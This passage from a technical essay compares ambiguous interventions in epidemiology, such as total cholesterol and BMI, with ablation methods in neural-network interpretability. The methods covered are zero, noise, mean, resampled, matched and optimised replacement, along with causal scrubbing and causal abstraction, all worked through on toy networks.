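- researchers can reliably work out that effect from the intervention they actually have.

A conceivable intervention may be physically impossible. Following Woodward, Dong notes that Newtonian mechanics determines how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as far away, even if nobody could move the Moon without disturbing something else.

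The two conditions distinguish an ill-defined effect from a poor tool. Dong thinks that Hernán and Taubman have shown only that diet and exercise are poor tools, because each affects mortality in ways that do not involve obesity. Researchers might be able to correct for this if they knew from other data how much exercise reduces mortality when weight stays the same. They could then subtract that amount, which is γ in the linear model. If no correction is possible in practice, interventions on obesity are ill-defined for that study, but obesity could still have a determinate effect. Whether it does depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which Dong says Hernán and Taubman do not address.

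Dong also thinks that Pearl underestimates how varied the problem is by treating race much like obesity. People disagree about what race is, and a better tool would not settle that disagreement, so an intervention on race could mean changing a person's genes, upbringing or ancestry.

### The four positions applied to cholesterol

The total cholesterol example is a useful test of Hernán and Taubman's consistency criterion because it specifies everything that matters for heart disease. The criterion handles both versions of the example correctly. Consistency fails when the probability of heart disease at medium cholesterol is 0.1 or 0.8 depending on how that level is reached, and holds when both routes give 0.3. But consistency would also fail if two drugs changed HDL and LDL identically and only one lowered blood pressure, so a failure shows that the results differ but not why.

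Pearl's instruction to change one variable and leave everything else alone is not enough here. With T for the total, the heart-disease score in Jørgensen and colleagues' example can take any of these forms:

2 × LDL − HDL = 2T − 3 × HDL = 3 × LDL − T

Raising T by one unit adds 2 points if HDL is held fixed and subtracts 1 point if LDL is held fixed. All three expressions describe the same body equally well. Holding both parts fixed would make it impossible to change the total, and as Dong points out, holding one part fixed just turns the intervention on the total into an intervention on the other part.

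Pearl's paper contains a better way to handle the case. It discusses partly specified actions such as "paint the wall red or blue", which produce a range of values unless the researcher adds further assumptions. Setting total cholesterol to medium is such an action, since it means "raise HDL and keep LDL low, or the reverse". The result is a range that includes 0.1 and 0.8, the answer Spirtes and Scheines also prefer. Pearl quotes an encyclopedia article on cholesterol to show that scientists normally describe the body in terms of states, not manipulations. But the states in that passage are mostly LDL and HDL concentrations, and the size of LDL particles, rather than total cholesterol.

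The intervention is ill-defined by VanderWeele's definition in the 0.1-or-0.8 example and well-defined in the 0.3 example. Specifying HDL and LDL as well as the total makes it well-defined in both. Unlike Dong, VanderWeele does not separate ambiguity about the parts of the target from ambiguity about its surroundings, such as the wind in the temperature example. VanderWeele also explains that, under certain assumptions, an estimate for an ambiguous variable is an average over the variable's versions, weighted by how common each version is among people who have the stated value. For medium cholesterol, that average is 0.61, the rate among people who already have it.

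In the 0.1-or-0.8 example, Dong's first condition rules out total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, regardless of the drug's quality. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL. Dong treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, and a small amount may be worth accepting because coarse variables are often easier to measure and support more general claims.

BMI probably has both problems. Exercise has benefits apart from weight loss, which makes it a poor tool for isolating the effect of BMI, and the evidence about waist and hip fat suggests that BMI does not have a fully determinate effect either. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a test that Yanovski and colleagues proposed. Researchers would randomly assign people to several programmes that cause weight loss in different ways. If the programmes improved health by similar amounts, that would be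 evidence that the weight loss itself was responsible.

Different results would be harder to interpret, since they could come from side effects, differences in where people lost fat, or both. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to measure fat distribution and likely side effects, such as improved fitness. If the programmes still gave different results in otherwise comparable groups who had lost the same amount of fat from the same places, side effects would be the more likely explanation.

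## Why "switched off" is an ambiguous state for a network component

Calling a neural network component "off" or "removed" is ambiguous, even though researchers can measure and set every number in the network. A similar ambiguity arises in obesity research, where epidemiologists disagree partly because nobody can measure or set everything that BMI leaves out.

An attention head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token position. If a researcher sets all 768 numbers, the rest of the network computes one definite result. The ambiguity arises when the researcher reports how well the model does "without the head", which could mean replacing the head's output with zeros, its average, or any of countless other vectors.

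*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* writes man(I = i) for setting all the detailed variables and reserves do for setting a coarse one. For example, the exact firing times of all the neurons in a brain determine whether it has a 30-hertz rhythm, but an instruction to make the rhythm present leaves the firing times unspecified. In ablation experiments, researchers set a detailed variable, the activation, but often report the effect of a coarse one with two values, on and off.

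Removing even a single simulated neuron can mean several things. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies models wired like real brains, treats clamping a neuron's state, blocking its outgoing synapses and deleting its variable as three interventions with different consequences. Its experiments clamp removed neurons to zero and include at least one comparison with blocked synapses to check that the main result does not depend on the choice.

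### A test for "off"

Let O be the set of vectors that count as "off" for a component A. Switching A off has a determinate effect on input x if

M(x | do(A = a)) = M(x | do(A = a′)) for every a and a′ in O

This definition has the same form as the cholesterol definition, with the vectors in O in place of the combinations of HDL and LDL. A researcher who cares about only one score can require equal scores instead of equal outputs. "Off" may then be determinate for one score and not for another, just as total cholesterol had a determinate effect on heart disease but not on Disease 1.

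The toy network from earlier, with H = X² and Y = H + X, fails the test if 0 and 4 both count as off, because replacing H with these values on the input 1 gives outputs of 1 and 5. If the output were instead 1 whenever H + X exceeded 10, and 0 otherwise, the input 4 would give H = 16 and an output of 1. Replacing H with any value of 6 or less would change the output to 0, so "off" could mean any of these values without affecting the result.

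A broad definition of "off" makes the test almost impossible to pass. Suppose O contains every constant vector, since no constant carries information about the current input. O then includes the vector that the component normally computes on x, and inserting that vector leaves the output unchanged. "Off" has a determinate effect only if every other vector in O also leaves the output unchanged, which would mean that the component has no effect on the output for x. Excluding that one vector from O doesn't help, because in a network like GPT-2 the output varies continuously with the activation, so vectors very close to the excluded one give almost the normal output. Researchers therefore need a narrower O, and they have to justify it by what they want to know.

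### Ablation as a high-level causal model

Geiger and colleagues describe ablation in terms of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Their high-level model has an input X, an output Y and a switch Z, which is normally 0. X and Z both affect Y:

Y = the network's normal output on X, if Z = 0

Y = D(X), if Z = 1

Here D is the degraded behaviour the researcher predicts. If the component is supposed to carry the concept "dog", D might be wrong captions for pictures of dogs and normal captions for everything else.

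Two maps connect this model to the network. The first, τ, translates states. It copies the input and output and sets Z to 0 if the component has the value the input normally gives it, or to 1 otherwise. The second, ω, translates interventions. It maps a change in the network's input to the same change in X, and it maps one chosen ablation, such as setting the component to zero, to the intervention that sets Z to 1.

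The abstraction is exact if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω and run the high-level model. For an ablation, Geiger and colleagues reduce this to the condition that the chosen ablation must produce the behaviour D.

Under τ, countless values of the component count as off (Z = 1), but under ω only the chosen ablation corresponds to "set Z to 1". In the toy network, setting H to 0 gives the output X, so D(X) = X predicts every output correctly. Setting H to 4 gives X + 4, which D(X) = X + 4 predicts equally well. The two resulting high-level models have the same diagram and the same switch, but the switch has a different effect in each. If ω mapped both ablations to "set Z to 1", no single D could be right for both.

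Permitting only one ablation avoids this conflict, as long as the researcher says which ablation "Z = 1" stands for. Rubenstein and colleagues similarly define agreement between models relative to a fixed set of permitted interventions. However, τ can give Z = 0 even when the researcher has just set Z to 1. On the input 2, for example, H is already 4, so setting it to 4 changes nothing. The same happens whenever someone zeroes a neuron that was already at zero. Z therefore records whether the component departs from its normal value, not whether it is absent.

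Geiger and colleagues use the same three variables for circuits, but for Z = 1 they predict that the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They also point out that the high-level model contains no variable for the concept. An ablation may show that a network uses the concept "dog", but it doesn't show how.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a high-level intervention to give the right prediction for every low-level intervention that realises it. If the high-level intervention is "off", the prediction must hold for every way of switching the component off, which implies the determinacy test. Exact agreement is rare, so researchers measure the error, and some earlier work takes the worst case while other work takes an average. If one off value in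 a hundred destroys a behaviour and the rest leave it intact, the worst-case error is large and the average is small. The average also depends on how often each value occurs, much as the Bayesian answer to the cholesterol question depended on the weights given to the two routes.

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, and deliberately broke some of the explanations. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only if they also checked the variables that the explanation left out. Their own measure, which samples from the matching low-level interventions, passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 samples. But they had built the maps between the two levels by hand, and nobody has such a map for a whole language model.

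### Features as weighted sums

Researchers also try to switch off features, which are properties such as positive sentiment that a network may represent as directions in activation space. A common way to read a feature is to take a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

f = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

When f is a weighted sum of two coordinates and both weights are 1, it has the same form as total cholesterol. Setting f to a chosen value puts only one condition on the activation, so 767 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream remain free.

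Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and a researcher wants to reduce the sum of its coordinates from 4 to 2. The two changes, d₁ and d₂, must add up to −2. The smallest edit in the ordinary Euclidean sense minimises d₁² + d₂², so it subtracts 1 from each coordinate to give (2, 0).

Another researcher might penalise changes to the first coordinate four times as heavily, perhaps because it usually varies half as much as the second. The quantity to minimise is now 4d₁² + d₂². At the minimum, a small further change in either coordinate must affect this quantity equally, so 8d₁ = 2d₂. This gives d₁ = −0.4 and d₂ = −1.6, and the new activation is (2.6, −0.6).

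If the network's output is the difference a₁ − a₂, the two edits give different answers, and changing only one coordinate gives two more:

| Edit | New activation | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| smallest ordinary edit | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| smallest edit with the penalty | (2.6, −0.6) | 2 | 3.2 |
| first coordinate only | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| second coordinate only | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |

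Lowering the sum by 2 can therefore leave the output unchanged, raise it or bring it to zero. Which edit is smallest depends on how the researcher measures distance, so choosing the smallest edit is not a neutral rule.

The effect would be unambiguous if the output depended on the activation only through the sum. For example, an output of 3(a₁ + a₂) is 6 after every edit in the table. Tsao and colleagues give the exact condition for outputs that are weighted sums, which is that the output's weights must be proportional to the feature's. Here they are not, since the feature's weights are (1, 1) and the output's are (1, −1). *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) makes the more general point that merging detailed variables into one makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the permitted interventions.

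A researcher who always edits in the same direction will not notice the problem. The theorem in *A Unified Theory of Scale* implies that if edits are restricted to one direction that changes the sum, the effect per unit of the sum is a single number. That number is 0 for the ordinary edit and −0.6 for the penalised one. A researcher using either edit could repeat the experiment on thousands of inputs and always get the same figure, as would a team that repeated a cholesterol trial with the same drug.

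As with total cholesterol, "holding everything else fixed" is ambiguous. Holding the difference fixed gives (2, 0), while holding the second coordinate fixed gives (1, 1). In Spirtes's example of two particles in separate places, there is some reason to prefer one description. Either particle can be moved alone, but reliably changing one weighted sum of their positions while keeping another the same would require a signal faster than light. The individual positions therefore seem to be the right variables. There is no such reason in neural networks, because changing a mixture of coordinates takes about as little code as changing one of them. Geiger and colleagues want researchers to be free to choose their units, and regard each choice as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

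If two features each combine several variables, even the apparent direction of causation can depend on which variable is edited. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality*, X is the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y is the average of Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ affects Y₁, and Y₂ affects X₂. Raising X changes Y if done through X₁ but not X₂, and raising Y changes X if done through Y₂ but not Y₁. An experimenter could therefore conclude that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that neither affects the other.

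The researcher needs a target value as well as a direction. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) calls turning a feature on or off "a non-binary problem" because the feature's coefficient can take any value in a continuous range. The example above used a sum of 2 for "off", but "off" might also mean a sum of 0, or the sum's average over ordinary inputs.

### When an edit is also fat-handed

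When a researcher switches off a head by replacing its whole output, "off" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the replacement vector. The edit is not a fat-handed intervention on the head, since it affects the rest of the network only through that output. But if the target is one of several features the output carries, the same edit is fat-handed, because it also overwrites the other features, which may have their own effects on the model's answer. Specifying all 768 numbers in the replacement vector removes the ambiguity but not these side effects.

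The worked example can show either problem. Suppose the sum represents sentiment and the difference represents tense. The edit to (2, 0) changes only sentiment, while the edit to (2.6, −0.6) also changes tense, which is a side effect. A researcher who knows about both features can ask for a sum of 2 and an unchanged difference, which only (2, 0) satisfies. A researcher who knows only about sentiment sees two edits that set it to the same value but give different outputs, and cannot tell which one avoids the side effect.

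Side effects of this kind seem to be common. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, which might suggest that changing a feature would change only that concept.

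To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used classifiers trained on the model's final layer to measure how far each concept had moved. The target moved in the expected direction, but many unrelated concepts moved too. They divided the target's change by the combined change in the unrelated concept values. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder, so the unrelated changes together were typically larger than the intended one. However, each comparison included seven to nine unrelated values, so a low ratio doesn't mean that any single one moved more than the target.

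Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features hardly interacted, though each still had side effects of its own. This additivity is useful because a researcher can measure an additive side effect and subtract it, like γ in the linear model of fat-handed interventions. However, the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar, and five times a feature's highest value is an extreme setting that may cause damage of its own. The experiment shows that features that look separate can have mixed effects, but not how often this happens with milder edits on ordinary text.

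### What an interpretability claim should specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They ask for three things:

- **The estimand**, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly.
- **The intervention class**, which is the set of manipulations that the claim is about.
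- **The equivalence class**, which is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in such a class and different values for different classes.

In the worked example, the effect of the feature on the output is a well-defined estimand only once the researcher specifies which edit to make. If it is the smallest ordinary edit that lowers the sum from 4 to 2, a₁ − a₂ does not change, so the effect is 0. If every edit that lowers the sum to 2 is allowed, the effect has no single value, and the researcher can report only a range or an average.

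Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to circuits. If ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, this supports "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation", but does not show that the behaviour depends on this circuit alone. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. They call these potential mismatches because authors may use a verb like "encodes" more loosely than its causal meaning suggests.

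Joshi and colleagues' formula for necessity has this ambiguity. They call a component S necessary on a particular input if the output would have been different without it, and they write "without it" as setting S to 0. In the toy network on the input 1, setting H to 0 changes the output from 2 to 1, so H appears necessary. But if the reference inputs were 1 and −1, the average of H would be 1, and replacing H with that average would leave the output at 2. Joshi and colleagues say a claim of necessity requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. It also requires a reason for choosing a particular replacement value.

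*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases where several explanations fit the evidence equally well from cases where the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about. Reporting the effect of a zero vector as the effect of a component's absence is an example of the second, and more data would not justify it.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The researchers in the cholesterol story measured only total cholesterol, so they could not know that there were two ways to reach a medium level. They also could not give the same patient both drugs from the same starting point. A researcher studying a neural network can distinguish the different ways of switching a component off and test each from the same starting point. Checking whether a list of candidate off values all give the same output on a given input takes one extra run per value. Spirtes and Scheines's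 "can't tell" is therefore rarely the best answer to a question about a network, since the researcher can report the range of results.

In another respect, switching off a network component is harder to define than changing a patient's cholesterol. Diets, drugs and the body's own chemistry limit how cholesterol can change, and doctors can ask which ways of changing it are realistic. A researcher can replace a component's output with any vector, including ones the network would never produce on a natural input, so the limits on what counts as "off" have to come from the researcher's question.

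Complete access to a system also doesn't reveal which variables matter. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Engineers had designed the chip in orderly modules, and Jonas and Kording could observe all of it, but the methods failed to recover its meaningful high-level structure. Someone studying an attention head can likewise read all 768 numbers in its output without knowing which combinations of them are the counterparts of HDL and LDL.

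## The replacement values in use: zero, noise, mean, resampled, matched and optimised

Published ablations use only a few replacement values, most of them older than today's language models. Li and Janson trace zeros, averages, noise and resampling to studies that removed parts of a model's input, such as pixels or words, to see which mattered.

A very small network is enough to make the options disagree. Suppose a component's activation a is a single number, which is 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network's output is

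(a − 2)²

The output is then 1 on every input. Producing it doesn't require information about whether a is 1 or 3, yet the output depends on a. Below, A(x) is the component's activation on input x, and X′ is an input drawn at random from the reference distribution.

### Zero

Zero ablation computes M(x | do(A = 0)). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with introducing it for attention heads in 2019, when they tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. The method needs no data and removes everything the component writes, both the part that varies with the input and the part that stays constant. In the two-value network, the output becomes (0 − 2)² = 4.

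García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it. Even so, zero isn't an obvious choice of replacement value, because it's arbitrary how much of the residual stream's constant part belongs to any one head.

To see why, take two heads in the same layer, with outputs h₁(r) and h₂(r), and choose any constant vector c. Add c to everything the first head writes and subtract it from everything the second head writes:

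(h₁(r) + c) + (h₂(r) − c) = h₁(r) + h₂(r)

The rest of the network receives only the sum, so the edited network gives the same output as the original on every input. But zeroing the first head leaves h₂(r) in the original network and h₂(r) − c in the edited one, which can lead to very different outputs.

The two-value network shows how far the result can move. Let the first head write a − k and the second write the constant k − 2, and let the output be the square of their sum. The sum is a − 2 for every k, so the output is always 1. With the first head at zero, the output is (k − 2)²:

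| k | First head writes | Second head writes | Normal output | Output with the first head at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | −9 or −7 | 8 | 1 | 64 |

Mean ablation does not have this problem. Adding c to the first head's output also adds c to its average, and the second head's −c still cancels it. The same is true when the replacement is an activation from another input. Any trained network has one particular k, but the networks in the table all make identical predictions, so apart from any penalty on large weights, the training loss doesn't favour one k over another.

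Real heads do seem to add constants. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites a warning from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that zeroing such a head could badly damage a model. In the paper's experiments, replacing the outputs of first-layer heads with their means gave a mean squared error of only 0.0002, so those outputs apparently depended little on the input.

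García-Carrasco and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence from GPT-2 small. Their algorithm worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the model's predictions changed by less than a set threshold. One task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer". When they replaced components with zeros, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Using means instead, they shrank it by 33% and kept 100% accuracy on this task, even with constants in place of 142 of the 144 heads.

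Zero makes more sense as a replacement value if the network was trained with zeroed activations. During training, dropout sets random activations to zero, and related methods skip whole layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that zero is typically outside the normal range of activations unless training included layer skipping of this kind. Li and Janson agree that dropout makes zero a reasonable signal for "no information", but warn that it also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components. Each component then looks less important, and computations are harder to locate.

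Zero is also a natural replacement value for features that are usually zero, as most sparse autoencoder features are by design. If a feature is 0 on 99% of inputs and 5 on the rest, its mean is 0.05, a value it never takes. Adding a constant to the feature would make it nonzero on most inputs, so its zero point is not arbitrary in the way a head's is. Setting a head's output to zero also shows exactly how the model would perform if the head were deleted and not replaced.

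Two experiments that use zero can still differ in what they hold fixed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two versions, full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation. In full ablation, everything after the zeroed head recomputes as usual. In pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher first runs the model normally and records how much each head attends to each position, then runs it again with the chosen head zeroed and all the heads forced to use the recorded attention weights. This changes the information that later heads move but not where they get it from. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applies both versions and finds similar results.

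Zero remains common in recent work. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) zeroes attention heads one at a time and finds that the head in the first layer has the largest effect. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zero groups of about five to ten heads in two language models trained for reasoning. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduces the smaller model's scores on all four maths and science benchmarks to 0, but raises the larger model's score on one maths exam from 40 to 50. The smaller model's collapse may mean that reasoning depends on information from those heads, or only that the model cannot work without the constants they add. Repeating the test with each head's mean output in place of zero would help distinguish the two.

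### Gaussian noise

Noise ablation disturbs an activation instead of overwriting it:

M(x | do(A = A(x) + ε))

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, or a vector of such numbers. In the two-value network, a − 2 is either −1 or 1, so the average output is 1 + σ². The result depends on how much noise the researcher adds. With σ = 0.1 the average is 1.01, which looks like no effect, while with σ = 3 it is 10.

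The best-known use of noise is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of where language models store facts. As Li and Janson describe it, Meng's team added noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The noise had three times the natural standard deviation of each coordinate. The team then restored the normal activation of one component, or of several neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the probability of "Paris" came back. The noise therefore corrupts the input rather than the component being tested.

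McGrath and colleagues define noise ablation as inserting the activation that the component computes from a noisy input, A(x + ε). This can give a different result from adding noise to the activation. Suppose the component in the two-value network computes 1 from negative inputs and 3 from positive ones. Noise in the input can only switch its activation between 1 and 3, so the output stays at 1 however large σ is.

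Noise also preserves some of the original information. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. Zero ablation is total, but noise ablation is partial because A(x) + ε still tends to be high when A(x) is high. When they reran the experiment on facts with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, so the model could often still recover something about the subject.

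*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that noise produces activations outside the normal range and may have no effect if the original activation is much larger than the noise.

### The mean

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over the reference distribution:

M(x | do(A = average of A(X′)))

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes the variation between inputs and keeps the constant part. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to test whether selected attention heads carried demographic information that affected the model's classifications. The study replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over all the images in the evaluation set. For comparison, it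 ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times.

The mean is easy to justify if the output is linear in the activation, with coefficients that do not depend on it. Li and Janson point out that, of all constants, the mean has the smallest average squared distance from the component's actual activations. In the linear case, it also gives the smallest average squared error in the output. For example, if the two-value network's output were 5a + 1, it would normally be 6 or 16, and replacing a with its mean of 2 would give 11, halfway between them.

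Suppose an activation a is always either 1 or 3, with a mean of 2, and the output is (a − 2)². The intact network always outputs 1, but replacing a with its mean gives 0. As Li and Janson observe, most networks are highly non-linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

McGrath and colleagues stress the difference between averaging activations and averaging effects. Mean ablation averages the activations first and then computes one output. Resample ablation computes an output for each borrowed activation and averages the results. In the two-value network:

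averaging activations: ((1 + 3)/2 − 2)² = 0

averaging effects: ((1 − 2)² + (3 − 2)²)/2 = 1

The difference between these results is 1, the variance of a. The difference equals the variance for any output of the form (a − k)². If the output is linear in the activation, the two methods give the same average output.

### Resampled activations

Resample ablation borrows the component's activation from another input, drawn at random:

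M(x | do(A = A(X′)))

In the two-value network, the activation taken from another input is 1 or 3, so the output is always 1. The ablation has no effect, which seems right for a component whose variation carries no information needed to compute the output.

Redwood Research defends resampling by interpreting the claim that a component doesn't matter to mean that the behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the component's activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the distribution and breaks the link with the input. Researchers must mean something weaker than that the network never uses the activation, because a fair test of that claim would be to replace the activation with an enormous number, which would break almost any model.

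By this standard, zero and mean ablation have three faults. They insert values the component may never produce, they can change measured performance unpredictably, and they remove variation the network may rely on. Mean ablation of the two-value network has all three. The mean, 2, is not one of the component's values, and the network normally outputs 1 only because a varies around 2. Mean ablation lowers the squared error from 1 to 0 if the correct answer is 0, but raises it from 1 to 4 if the correct answer is 2. Resampling leaves the error at 1 in both cases.

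A single borrowed activation can be unrepresentative, so resampling usually takes more runs than zero or mean ablation. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model, borrowing activations from 15 other prompts for each prompt. On average this removed almost all of the ablated layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word, but the effect varied a lot between borrowed activations. They still consider resampling probably the most principled option because every replacement is a naturally occurring activation. However, a borrowed activation also carries information about another prompt, which may conflict with what other components have computed from the original.

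In practice, the choice may matter less than these arguments suggest. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, compared zeros, means and resampling on the 16 heads of a small language model throughout its training. To resample, they processed 25 inputs at a time and gave each input the activations of its neighbour. All three methods gave similar curves for most heads, but one head's curve had a peak partway through training that appeared only with zeros. Resampling distinguished the types of head most clearly, but the differences were small enough that they used means by default.

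### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research extended resampling into causal scrubbing, a test for whole explanations. The researcher draws a diagram of the network's computation and a simpler diagram of what it supposedly computes, then specifies which component corresponds to each step in the simpler diagram. In Redwood's example, each input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of the two is, and C doesn't matter.

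If the hypothesis is right, A should play the same role for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Swapping A's activations between them should therefore do no harm. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Choose an input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and has a role in the hypothesis, choose another input at random on which that role has the same result.
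3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, choose any input at random and take all of their activations from it.
4. Work backwards through the components in step 2 in the same way, then compute the output from the resulting mixture.
5. Repeat many times and compare the average score with that of the intact network.

Ordinary resampling treats a component the way C is treated here. The hypothesis about A is more specific, so it allows a more limited test, in which the replacement must come from an input that matches the original on one property. Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model. A large change in the score counts against a hypothesis, but some wrong hypotheses can pass, because the method tests only whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are interchangeable.

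### Matched inputs

Matched-counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from an input that resembles the original as closely as possible but lacks the information under study. If π(x) is the matched version of x, the ablation computes

M(x | do(A = A(π(x))))

Hanna and colleagues (2023) used this method to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the next two digits should be greater than 12. They made the matched prompt by changing the first year to end in 01, which removes the reason to prefer larger endings. Some papers also call this method resample ablation. For example, the comparison of 16 heads described above lists Hanna and colleagues' study under resampling, whereas Li and Janson distinguish matched values from resampled ones.

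A well-matched input preserves grammar, length and subject matter, so the replacement usually fits what the rest of the network has computed. But someone has to design the matches separately for each task. Li and Janson note that the two prompts usually need identical tokens in all but a few positions, and that suitable pairs may not exist for more general behaviours.

In the two-value network, every matched input gives an activation of 1 or 3, so the output remains 1. But this ablation is partial and can miss a component the network needs. Suppose a is 1 in questions and 3 in statements, and the matched inputs differ from the originals only in the names they mention. Then the replacement always equals the original activation, so the ablation has no effect even if the output depends entirely on a. This shows that the component does not carry the names, but it doesn't show that the network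 could work without it.

Counterfactual mean ablation averages the activations from matched inputs:

M(x | do(A = average of A(π(X′))))

Using a single average for the whole task makes the ablation total. In the indirect-object experiments, however, the average for each prompt came only from ABC prompts with the same template, so the replacement still depended on the template, though not on the names. In the two-value network, the result depends on the mix of matched inputs. If a fraction p of them have an activation of 3 and the rest have an activation of 1, their average is 1 + 2p and the output is (2p − 1)². The output is 0 for an even mix and 1 if all the matched inputs have the same activation.

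### An optimised constant

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X | do(A = a)), M(X))

where L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output on the same input X. They think the importance of a component should reflect the best performance the model could achieve without it. If one uninformative constant ruins the output and another preserves it, the damage from the first cannot be due only to the loss of information. By construction, no other constant does less damage on average.

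If L is the squared difference between the outputs, the quantity to minimise in the two-value network is

((a − 2)² − 1)²

This is 0 at both a = 1 and a = 3, so either constant leaves the output at 1. More than one constant can therefore achieve the smallest possible damage.

Real networks have no formula for a*, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the damage. In the two-value network, the slope at the mean, a = 2, is exactly zero, so gradient descent would stay there and give an output of 0. Starting slightly to either side would lead it to 1 or 3.

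For attention heads, the optimised constant replaces the smaller vector that the head computes before a final matrix expands it to the size of the residual stream. This prevents the constant from changing the stream in directions the head could never affect. Earlier methods for shrinking networks similarly replaced a block's output with a trained constant, but not to measure importance.

An optimised constant requires a training run and is specific to the task and the measure of damage. Li and Janson also acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong, exact information, no constant may be neutral for the network. They add that when they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, the optimised constants may bring out mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

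### Comparison

The table shows the output of the two-value network under each method and whether the result can change when a constant moves from one head to another in the same layer.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Total or partial | What remains of the component | Output (normally 1) | Affected by moving a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | total | nothing | 4 | yes |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε | partial | a blurred version of the original activation | 1 + σ² on average | no |
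| Mean | average of A(X′) | total | its constant part | 0 | no |
| Resampled | A(X′) | total | its usual range of values | 1 | no |
| Matched | A(π(x)) | partial | whatever the matched input shares with the original | 1 | no |
| Counterfactual mean | average of A(π(X′)) | total if there is one average for the task | the average over matched inputs | 0 to 1 | no |
| Optimised | a* | total | the constant that best preserves the output | 1 | no |

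## Separating lost information from other damage

In the two-value network, setting the activation to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, although it removes no information the output requires. All the damage therefore comes from the inserted value. In a real network, a drop in performance can come from both lost information and this kind of damage, and its size doesn't show how much each contributes.

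### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing an activation can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input that later parts of the network used. Spoofing occurs when the replacement brings in information of its own. That information may lead the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what other components have computed and push later activations into states that never occurred in training.

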